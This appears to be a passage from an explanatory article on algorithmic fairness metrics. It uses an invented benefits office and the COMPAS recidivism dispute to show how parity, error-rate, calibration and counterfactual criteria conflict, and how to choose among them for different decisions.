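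A tool can have equal selection rates even if it selects carelessly in one group. Suppose the office keeps its 200 flags in group A, of which 120 are correct, and picks 200 people in group B by lottery. Both selection rates are 20%, but about 120 of the flags in group B fall on sound claims, compared with 80 in group A. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later.

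It can also happen without malice. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of a company that knows one group of applicants well and has little experience of the other. If it hires both at the same rate, it will make more bad choices in the unfamiliar group, whose members will then seem to be worse workers. The chapter also tests the metric on US credit scores from 2003, with outcomes for 174,047 people. When the cut-offs equalised approval rates between racial groups, the false positive rate was more than three times as high for Black people as for Asian people. (A false positive here is an approval for somebody who goes on to fall seriously behind on a debt.)

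### Equal rates among comparable people

Conditional statistical parity is less sweeping. It requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, W:

P(D = 1 ∣ W = w, G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ W = w, G = B), for every value w

Ruf and Detyniecki give the example of an insurer that treats earlier fraud convictions as a legitimate reason to check a claim. People with convictions may then face more checks than people without them, but two people with the same history should have the same chance of a check.

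Suppose the benefits office gives extra scrutiny to people with irregular earnings, because their income is harder to report correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 125 of 250 flagged (50%) | 375 of 750 flagged (50%) |
| Steady earnings | 75 of 750 flagged (10%) | 25 of 250 flagged (10%) |
| Everyone | 200 of 1,000 flagged (20%) | 400 of 1,000 flagged (40%) |

The gap of 20 percentage points disappears when people with the same type of earnings are compared. Whether the gap is justified depends on whether irregular earnings are a legitimate reason for scrutiny, which can't be determined from the data. Some people would say they aren't if group B has irregular earnings because employers won't give its members permanent contracts.

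Conditioning on a badly chosen W can hide almost any disparity. The office that flagged everyone in the south of the city, and so 80% of group B and 20% of group A, would pass if it treated district as a legitimate factor, because within each district both groups are flagged at the same rate. *Classification* warns evaluators not to condition on a factor that is itself the means of discrimination, such as a needlessly high educational requirement that fewer people in one group can meet.

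### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues wanted a metric that a perfect tool would always pass. They proposed equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The moral case for equal error rates is that people with the same true outcome should have the same chance of each decision, so that no group suffers more from the tool's mistakes. This depends entirely on how well Y, the recorded outcome, matches the true one. If Y is an arrest record that misses more offenders in one district, equal error rates mean only that the tool's predictions differ from arrest records at the same rates in each group.

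Hardt, Price and Srebro also proposed equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that covers only people whose actual outcome is favourable. In their example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. The metric does not require equal chances among people who would default.

The name "equal opportunity" can mislead when Y = 1 is not the favourable outcome. Hardt and colleagues let Y = 1 stand for the favourable outcome, so the usual definition of equal opportunity is equal true positive rates. In the benefits office, Y = 1 is an error, and equal true positive rates show only that people with errors are equally likely to be caught in both groups. People with sound claims deserve to be left alone, and their chance of that is 90% in group A but 73.3% in group B. The office therefore satisfies the formula for equal opportunity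 but not the reasoning behind it. Predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates, is closer to the original idea here.

Flagging a random 60% of group B would keep the true positive rates equal, because it would catch 60% of the errors in group B, as the tool does in group A. But 60% of the honest people in group B would face a check, compared with 10% in group A.

Equalized odds rules out that lottery, but an office can satisfy it by making the tool worse for the group it serves better. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust a finished tool, using some randomness, so that it meets the metric. If the benefits office has only the flags, it could randomly drop about 27 of the 200 flags in group A and add flags for 160 of the other 800 people. On average, group A's true positive rate would stay at 60%, while its false positive rate would rise from 10% to 26.7%, the same as group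 B's. About 133 more honest people in group A would face a check, without any benefit to group B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object that when risk is distributed differently in two groups, equalising error rates often means treating low-risk people in one group as high-risk and high-risk people in the other as low-risk. Hardt and colleagues defend the requirement on the grounds that it gives an organisation a reason to improve its tool, because the organisation can't benefit from accuracy in one group until it achieves the same in the others. This is a good argument if better data on the badly served group exist, but otherwise the requirement may only redistribute errors among the groups.

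### Equal precision and calibration

Equal precision means that a flag is equally strong evidence of an error in each group:

P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = B)

When precision is equal, staff have no reason to take a flag more seriously for one group than for another. But precision covers only people with flags. Among people without one, 90% of group A's claims are in order but only 73.3% of group B's. The office could also keep precision equal while flagging almost no one in one group. If it flagged five people in group A, three of them correctly, and 400 people in group B, 240 of them correctly, precision would be 60% in both groups, but 197 errors in group A would go unnoticed.

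Calibration within groups applies the same idea to the whole range of scores. Writing S for the score:

P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

The benefits office's counts include only flags, so here is one set of scores that would fit them if the tool flags everyone with a score of 60%.

| Score | Group A, people | Group A, errors | Group B, people | Group B, errors |
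|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 640 | 32 | 80 | 4 |
| 30% | 160 | 48 | 520 | 156 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 400 | 240 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. For example, 48 of 160 and 156 of 520 are both 30%. But the flags based on these scores fail three of the five metrics in the first table. The threshold leaves scores of both 5% and 30% unflagged, and far more of group B's unflagged members have a score of 30%.

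Developers often get calibration without trying. *Classification* reports that a standard model for predicting income from US census data, with no adjustment for fairness, was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that developers tried to make a model fair.

Calibration is also compatible with crude profiling. Suppose the base rates are 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The office could give everyone their group's base rate as a score and flag every score above 30%. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, and the tool would flag everyone in group B and no one in group A.

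Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could use a calibrated score to exclude low-risk minority applicants without using race. Suppose that in a mostly minority neighbourhood, half the applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood gives them all a score of 20%, which is calibrated because it matches their average risk. If the bank lends only to people with a score below 10%, it refuses everyone there, including the half whose income and credit history would have shown they were low-risk.

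### Independence, separation and sufficiency

*Classification* sorts the group metrics into three families. Two variables are independent (⊥) if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other.

| Family | Statement | In words | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | D ⊥ G | A person's group doesn't help you guess the decision. | Demographic parity |
| Separation | D ⊥ G ∣ Y | Once you know the true outcome, the group doesn't help you guess the decision. | Equalized odds. Equal opportunity and predictive equality each cover one value of Y. |
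| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ G ∣ D | Once you know the decision, the group doesn't help you guess the true outcome. | Equal precision covers D = 1. Calibration within groups uses S in place of D. |

Conditional statistical parity requires the decision D to be independent of group G given a chosen factor W, written D ⊥ G ∣ W. It has the same form as separation, with W in place of the outcome. Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration. If a tool gives scores out of ten, sufficiency requires a score of 7 to correspond to the same error rate in each group, but that rate need not be 70%.

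Separation and sufficiency use the same variables, but separation compares groups' predictions among people with the same actual outcome, while sufficiency compares groups' actual outcomes among people with the same prediction. The honest applicant who compared false positive rates was relying on separation, and the manager who compared precision was relying on sufficiency. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Benger and Ligett, notes that a tool cannot satisfy both except in trivial cases.

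*FAIRMETRICS* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a free software package that uses the same three families. Its demonstration model predicts which hospital patients with respiratory failure will die within 28 days. The model flagged 17% of women and 8% of men, and it missed 38% of the women who died and 62% of the men who died. Its precision was 62% for women and 66% for men, which is not a statistically significant difference. The model clearly failed independence and separation, but there was no clear sign that it failed sufficiency. If flagged patients received closer care, the model would disadvantage men, because it missed a larger share of those who died.

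All of these metrics except conditional parity use only the group, the outcome and the decision or score. Hardt and colleagues prove that tests limited to this information cannot distinguish between some cases that most people would judge differently. In their example, one lender's best score combines an applicant's financial activity with a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home. Another lender's best score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between races and determines the chance of repayment. Race, score and repayment have the same statistical relationship in both cases, so any such test produces the same result for both lenders, even though only one is profiling by race. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator has to know what the inputs are and how the variables affect one another.

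### Similar treatment for similar people

A tool can satisfy a group metric and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. Dwork and colleagues proposed a metric for individuals. If p(x) is the probability that the tool flags person x, then for every pair of people x and y:

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here the distance d(x, y), which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task. If two claimants are 0.1 apart and one has a 30% chance of being flagged, the other's chance must be between 20% and 40%.

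An ordinary threshold breaks this rule. With a cut-off of 50%, the office always flags a claimant who scores 51% and never flags one who scores 49%, although the two hardly differ. To comply, the office would have to flag claimants near the cut-off at random, with a probability that rises gradually with the score.

Choosing the distance measure, d, is the difficult part. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or civil rights organisation would set it and the public could debate it, but they admit that getting such a measure is one of the biggest challenges for their approach. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) objects that the definition moves the responsibility for fairness from the tool to the distance measure. If the measure places people far apart because of their race, a tool that discriminates by race can satisfy the definition.

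Corbett-Davies and Goel favour the more practical standard of treating people with the same risk alike, using the most accurate risk estimate available. This avoids arguments about distance, but it brings back every problem with the target outcome. Two patients with the same predicted cost count as "similar" even if one is much sicker.

The formula also limits how differently a tool may treat people without ever requiring it to treat them differently. Bothmann and colleagues point out that Aristotle's account of justice also requires treating unequal cases unequally. An office that gave every claimant a 30% chance of a check, whatever the evidence, would satisfy the formula under any distance measure.

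Dwork and colleagues describe an example in which a lender shows one advertisement to people with high credit scores and a less generous one to people with low scores. Nearly all members of a minority have low scores, while most other people have high ones. The lender can replace the less generous advertisement with a hostile message and drive the minority away, while still treating people with similar scores identically.

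### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with an imagined version of the same person. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For someone in group B with records x:

P(D_B = 1 ∣ x, G = B) = P(D_A = 1 ∣ x, G = B)

D_B is the tool's actual decision about a person. D_A is the decision it would have made if the person had belonged to group A and everything that group membership affects had changed accordingly. To work out D_A, an evaluator needs a causal model, which is a diagram with arrows showing which variables affect which, plus an equation for each variable that an arrow points to.

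Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance:

race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. People of a certain race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer can see what car someone drives but not how aggressive they are.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the redness of a driver's car, on a scale from 0 to 10, equals the driver's aggression, plus 2 points if the driver belongs to that race. One driver of that race has a car with a redness of 5.

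1. The evaluator works backwards from the records to the hidden cause. The driver's aggression must be 3.
2. The evaluator changes the driver's race in the model and leaves the aggression at 3.
3. The evaluator works forwards again. The driver would have chosen a car with a redness of 3.

An insurer that charges £100 per point of redness would charge this driver £500 in the actual world and £300 in the imagined one, so its price is unfair even though it never uses race. In this example, the tool has to use race to be fair. An insurer that knows the driver's race can subtract the 2 points before setting the price and charge £300 in both worlds.

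The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. Some variations allow the attribute to affect the decision through approved paths. For example, a society may accept that sex influences a decision through a person's choice of occupation.

Counterfactual fairness does not require a tool to be accurate. An office that checked everyone born in March would satisfy the definition, because group membership doesn't affect a person's month of birth. The result also depends on whether the causal diagram is correct, since nobody can observe the counterfactual world. For example, an insurer that left out the arrow from race to red cars would judge its prices to be fair.

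*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness achieves little more than equal selection rates. In the insurance example, the fair price depends only on aggression, which is equally common in every race, so average prices are equal too. Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, rejected the equivalence in 2024. Equal selection rates don't guarantee counterfactual fairness. An insurer that surcharged the most aggressive tenth of one race and the calmest tenth of another would have equal selection rates, but many drivers would pay a different price if their race changed.

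A deeper objection is that nobody can change a person's race or sex while everything else stays fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that counterfactual fairness implicitly assumes this is possible. If a Black woman who grew up in a segregated part of Chicago had been White, she would probably have had different parents, neighbours and schools, and strangers would have treated her differently all her life. An evaluator who ignores these differences tests little more than the effect of the race recorded on a form, but changing all of them may describe a different person.

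Kusner and colleagues have a reply to the simple version of the objection. Their definition holds fixed only what the attribute does not cause. The colour of the car changes with the driver's race, and in a fuller model the neighbourhood and the school would change too. By contrast, when Lighthouse Reports altered one characteristic at a time in copies of Rotterdam's data, it kept everything else the same. That was a reasonable way to test whether the model used a characteristic directly, but it did not test counterfactual fairness.

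A harder problem remains, because the calculation needs something about the person that would have been the same in either group, such as aggression in the insurance example. In a model of law school admissions, a student's underlying knowledge might serve, but not if race affects schooling and schooling affects knowledge. The evaluator would then need something that race doesn't affect, such as innate talent, which nobody can measure. Narrower questions are easier to answer. An employer can test whether its software would rank the same CV differently under another name, because it can change the name and leave the rest of the page as it is.

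## Why the metrics conflict

The invented benefits office passes the test of equal precision but fails the test of equal false positive rates. COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, has the same pattern. In 2016 it became the subject of the best-known argument about fairness metrics. The tool, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates a score from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and criminal records. The questionnaire does not ask about race. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to help decide which defendants to release before trial.

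### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias*, a ProPublica article by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), called the software biased against Black people. It opened with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old arrested after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. She got a high risk score, while Vernon Prater, a White man with a conviction for armed robbery, got a low one after shoplifting tools worth about the same. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

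Two cases prove little, so the reporters also obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and searched court records for later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts. The reporters counted people as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
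| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low risk score.

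Northpointe replied that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. It argued that a judge who sees a flag should care about how often flags are right, and this rate was about the same for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated by race.

In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica said it had accounted for base rates. After adjusting for criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending, it found Black defendants 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score. Northpointe had also objected that a cut-off of 5 was too low. ProPublica replied that the gap grew when only scores of 8 or more counted as flags, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely to be flagged as their White counterparts.

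Another of ProPublica's answers was wrong. It compared likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), which were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants, and concluded that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of White defendants with higher scores reoffended, against 63% of Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score should change an estimate of the risk. A higher score was weaker evidence about Black defendants, but their base rate was higher, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

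### Corrections and later studies

ProPublica's mistake with the two-year cut-off inflated precision, the metric Northpointe relied on, but barely affected the error rates ProPublica relied on. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 reoffenders who should not have been in the data. Without them, precision falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for White defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the true positive rates barely change. The mistake therefore does not undermine ProPublica's main finding. Northpointe had used the same faulty data in its defence without noticing the problem.

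Researchers are still reanalysing the data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies three causal inference methods and estimates racial bias against Black and Hispanic people in the dataset at between 12% and 19%. Such estimates are valid only if the records include every other relevant difference between the groups, and a county's court files probably don't.

Less research looks at what judges did with the scores. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. Judges confined people with low scores much less often than comparable people in the earlier period, and people with high scores much more often. Confinement fell for both Black and White defendants, but the gap between them widened. Someone who wants fewer people in jail and someone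 who wants a smaller racial gap could reasonably disagree about whether that was an improvement. (A comparison over time may also pick up other changes in the courts.)

COMPAS is still used in some places. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections uses a version called COMPAS-R to help assign new prisoners to programmes, under a policy that took effect in October 2024 (*Initial Classification COMPAS Business Process*, 2024).

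### The equation that links the metrics

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right because false positive rates and precision are mathematically linked. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate, and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones gives

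(1 − precision) / precision = FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p)

which rearranges to

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain the COMPAS results. If a tool has the same precision for two groups with different base rates, it cannot also have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both groups, unless its flags are all correct or all wrong.

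In the benefits office, precision and the true positive rate are both 60% in each group, and the base rates are 20% and 40%.

- Group A: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10%
- Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 26.7%

No other false positive rates are possible with those figures, whatever software the office buys.

If the office also required a false positive rate of 10% in group B and kept precision at 60%, the true positive rate in that group would have to fall from 60% to 22.5%. The tool would then wrongly flag 60 people and correctly flag 90, and it would miss 310 of the group's 400 errors instead of 160. Chouldechova made the same calculation for COMPAS and found that giving Black defendants the false positive rate of White defendants at equal precision would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%.

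The other option is to let precision differ between groups. If COMPAS had the same error rates for Black defendants as it has for White defendants, 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged White defendants. Judges who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged Black defendants more severely than flagged White defendants.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentences. If a judge added a year to the sentence of every defendant the tool flagged, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than White defendants. Among those who would reoffend, the gap would be about 2.4 months. These gaps would arise even though flagged defendants reoffend at roughly the same rate in both groups.

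### The impossibility theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: scores must be calibrated within groups, the average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in each group, and the average score of people who don't have it must also be the same in each group. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

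The proof adds up everyone's scores. If 100 people have a score of 30% and the scores are calibrated, 30 of those people have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. So the total of all the scores in a group equals the number of people in it with the outcome. Let x be the average score of people in the benefits office with sound claims and y the average score of people with errors. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so:

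- Group A: 800x + 200y = 200
- Group B: 600x + 400y = 400

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every sound claim must score 0% and every claim with an error must score 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be equivalent and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three fairness conditions but doesn't help anyone pick claims.

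Otherwise, the groups' average scores can differ, as they do with the office's calibrated scores from earlier. The averages for people with errors are fairly close, at 44% in group A and 48% in group B, but for people with sound claims they are 14% in group A and 35% in group B.

The proof does not depend on software, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers face the same limits. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found a similar pattern in 2018 when they asked online volunteers to predict reoffending from short descriptions of Broward County defendants that did not mention race. The volunteers wrongly predicted reoffending for about 37% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the White ones. Dressel and Farid also argued that the volunteers were as accurate as COMPAS. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* disputes this, arguing that the study shows the software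 beat individual volunteers and tied with the combined answers of 20.

### How close a tool can get

Auditors seldom demand exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that accepting a small gap on every metric does not remove the conflict altogether. As the permitted gap on the three conditions shrinks towards zero, either the base rates must become nearly equal or the predictions must become nearly perfect. The gaps that auditors permit can be wide, however, and at those widths the theorem still leaves many combinations of unequal base rates and imperfect predictions possible.

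In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues used mathematical analysis and experiments on five real datasets. They found that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models can satisfy equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision together, even when base rates differ moderately. Chouldechova had already found a similar result for COMPAS, where letting precision differ by as little as five percentage points between Black and White defendants allowed a large range of possible error rates.

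The benefits office could follow DWP and treat a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as acceptable. Suppose it keeps the flags in group A unchanged and gets a tool that makes 200 correct flags and 72 wrong ones in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 12% | 1.20 |
| Precision | 60% | 73.5% | 1.23 |

All three metrics now pass, although one group's base rate is twice the other's. The selection rates, 27.2% and 20%, still fail. If the limit were instead a difference of five percentage points, the true positive rate and precision would also fail.

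Tolerance makes this combination of results mathematically possible, but the office can't get them by moving the threshold on its existing tool, whose highest score in group B is 60%. To reach a precision of 73.5%, it needs inputs that separate sound claims from bad ones better than its current inputs do.

An organisation that can't get better information may have to discard some of what it has to satisfy two metrics at once. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that a developer can keep scores calibrated and equalise one type of error rate between groups. The method randomly selects some people in the better-served group and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. Those people lose the benefit of their own records, and the group's error rate rises to match the other group's. Pleiss and colleagues found this troubling, and it would be hard to justify to a jailed defendant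 whose score had been replaced.

### Hedden's coins

The theorems show that a tool usually can't satisfy every metric. The conclusion that fair prediction is usually impossible depends on the assumption that fairness requires satisfying all of them. The philosopher Brian Hedden rejected that assumption in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021).

In his argument, people in two rooms each hold a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. A tool reads the labels and predicts heads for any coin with a chance above 50%. Suppose the first room has 60 coins with a 75% chance and 40 with a 12.5% chance, and the second has 50 coins with a 60% chance and 50 with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, these are the results.

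| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The tool seems to give no one in either room grounds for complaint, since it uses the best possible information about each coin and applies one rule to everybody, regardless of room. Yet it fails on selection rates, both kinds of error rate and precision, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of these metrics is a necessary condition of fairness. Calibration within groups is the main metric his argument does not rule out, since the labels mean the same thing in both rooms. The argument therefore counts against Northpointe's defence, which relied on precision, as well as ProPublica's criticism. Even if Hedden is right, a failed metric may still be a warning sign,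 and a fair prediction may still lead to an unfair decision.

Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a COMPAS score of 7 describes how often other people with similar answers were arrested. A defendant's score therefore depends on who those other people are and which questions Northpointe asked. Viganò and colleagues argue that predictions of this kind may need group fairness metrics even if predictions about coins don't. This weakens the analogy but doesn't explain why the extra requirement should be equal error rates in particular.

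In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that it can be wrong in itself for a model to perform worse for a group that society has systematically disadvantaged. Nobody in Hedden's rooms has suffered an injustice, so his example can't show what developers owe to people who have. Lazar and Stone's view explains why the same gap in error rates might matter for race and not for left-handedness, but to apply it, an evaluator must decide which groups are disadvantaged and why the model performs worse for them.

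In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman defends a different use of errors, which is to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. She argues that precision concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness also concerns what the judge does and who is harmed by mistakes. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 1.5 Black defendants for each Black reoffender it missed, but only 0.76 White defendants for each White reoffender it missed. If a court thinks that jailing a harmless person is about as bad as releasing a dangerous one, it should ask why the ratio differs by race. Hellman treats such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof, which is compatible with Hedden's conclusion.

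Hedden's example seems enough to show that unequal error rates are not always unfair. But it gives no reason to ignore them in a real tool, because the example relies on labels with each person's true risk, and no real tool has such labels.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

A tool can hold two groups to the same standard and still have different error rates for them, because one group may include more people whose outcomes are easy to predict. An evaluator who wants to know whether the standard is the same should look at people near the decision threshold, whom statisticians call marginal, but error rates also include everyone far from it. This problem, called inframarginality, is the basis of Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to equalising error rates.

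Suppose 600 more people from group B apply to the benefits office, all with very simple claims and no errors, and the tool flags none of them. The group's false positive rate halves, from 160 in 600 to 160 in 1,200, or 13.3%. Nothing changes for the 1,000 people who had already applied, including the 160 with sound claims who face a check. An office could therefore lower its false positive rate by attracting applicants with simple claims, and a police force could do so by arresting more people who pose no risk. Precision has a related flaw, because it averages over everyone above the threshold, however far above it they are.

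One reply to this objection is that the spread of risk scores depends partly on the developer's choices. A tool with few useful inputs for one group will give most of its members similar scores, even if their true risks vary widely. Irene Chen and colleagues made this point in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), which separates gaps in error rates into parts due to the model, small samples and missing information. When the cause is small samples or missing information, they recommend collecting more data instead of forcing the error rates to match. On this view, inframarginality is a good reason not to equalise error rates mechanically, but before dismissing a gap on those grounds, an evaluator should check whether better inputs would shrink it.

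Another reply is to combine two tests, one comparing groups' selection rates and the other comparing how often their selections prove correct. Either test alone can suggest a double standard where none exists. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) proves that if both tests suggest a double standard against the same group, that conclusion is right, provided that one group's share of the people at each level of risk rises or falls steadily as risk increases. This assumption held approximately in data on lending, education and criminal justice, including the COMPAS data.

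For example, DWP's figures for benefit advances show that the model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 more often than those aged 35 to 44, but with lower precision. Both results suggest that the model flagged older claimants on weaker evidence. Since DWP describes a single cut-off, the model's scores probably overstated older claimants' risk, if the assumption holds and refusals are a fair measure of fraud. The combined test is inconclusive for couples, because the two tests disagree, and for non-UK nationals, because precision barely differed.

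## Matching the metric to the decision

An imperfect tool usually can't satisfy every metric when base rates differ between groups, so an evaluator has to decide which gaps matter most. That choice depends on what the decision does to people and on what the evaluator believes about the records and the groups. The formulas don't help with the choice, because they are the same whether a flag leads to a home visit or a hospital appointment.

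### What to look at in a decision

A flag is a burden in some decisions and a benefit in others. Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, suggest as a rule of thumb that fairness usually depends more on precision when a flag leads to punishment, and more on the true positive rate when it brings help that people would otherwise miss.

The same flag can help one person and harm another. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, give the example of a treatment that prevents a deadly disease but has severe side effects. It benefits patients who would have developed the disease but harms those who would not. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that the usual metrics implicitly treat a positive decision as equally valuable in both cases. An evaluator can drop this assumption by valuing each of the four cells of the confusion matrix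 separately, from the affected person's point of view.

Different errors also harm different people. An honest claimant bears all the harm of a wrong flag, while taxpayers share the cost of a missed error. The same error can harm one person more than another. Weerts and colleagues note that a job interview is worth more to someone who is out of work, so equal error rates can hide unequal harm if one group has higher unemployment.

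The choice of metric also depends on whether the resource is scarce. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with diabetes screening, using survey data on 18,000 US patients. They assume that a test is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5% and that the health system could afford to screen everyone. Doctors would then screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. To equalise the rates without changing the total number of tests, they would have to screen White patients with a risk as low as 1% and skip Asian patients with a risk below about 2.5%. Both changes do harm on average, and because tests aren't scarce, skipping an Asian patient doesn't free up a test that a White patient needed.

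Free rides to court are different, because a budget limits how many a city can offer. Many Americans miss court dates for lack of transport, and a missed date can lead to arrest and jail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides for 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents. As in Boston, the Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximize appearances produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produced 710. A city could reasonably choose either the 20 additional appearances or the more even split.

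An evaluator also has to consider whether the outcome record can be trusted. Weerts and colleagues borrow an example in which bank clerks are more lenient with men than with women about repayment deadlines. Women then have more late payments on record, and error rates based on that record partly reflect the clerks' leniency toward men. Equal selection rates don't depend on the record, but they make sense here only if the evaluator has another reason to think that men and women repay equally often.

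The cause of a difference between groups also matters. If one group has lower grades because its schools were worse, many people would say an employer shouldn't hold those grades against applicants from that group. Equal interview rates are one way to act on that view. But the argument works only if selection benefits everyone who is selected. Suppose poverty and bad food have left one group with more cases of the deadly disease. Equal treatment rates would then deny treatment to people in that group who need it, which would add to the injustice.

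### Four decisions

| | Fraud investigation | Extra medical care | Loan | Pretrial detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What selection brings | A burden | A benefit | A benefit to people who can repay, a harm to those who can't | A severe burden |
| Who loses from a wrong selection | The honest claimant | A sicker patient who misses a place | The borrower and the lender | A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble |
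| Who loses from a missed case | Taxpayers | The patient | The applicant who would have repaid, and the lender | Victims of new crimes |
| Limit on numbers | Staff time | Programme places | Usually none | Jail space, loosely |
| Outcome record | Poor, unless staff also check unflagged claims | Cost is poor, blood tests are better | Good for people who got loans, missing for the rest | Good for missed court dates, poor for crime |

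In a fraud investigation, honest claimants can fairly expect the same chance of avoiding a check whichever group they belong to, which supports equal false positive rates. A manager can still defend equal precision, because equalizing false positive rates while also keeping precision equal would let many more errors through. The choice of metric should take into account how severe the check is. Equal precision may be enough if a flag means a day's wait, but the false positive rate seems much more important if a flag leads to stopped payments or a search of someone's home.

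When a programme offers extra medical care, the natural requirement is that equally sick patients have an equal chance of a place. This means comparing true positive rates across groups, with illness rather than cost as the outcome. Places are limited, so giving one to a healthier patient denies it to a sicker one. People can still disagree about whether the programme should take the sickest patients or those it can help most, who may not be the same people.

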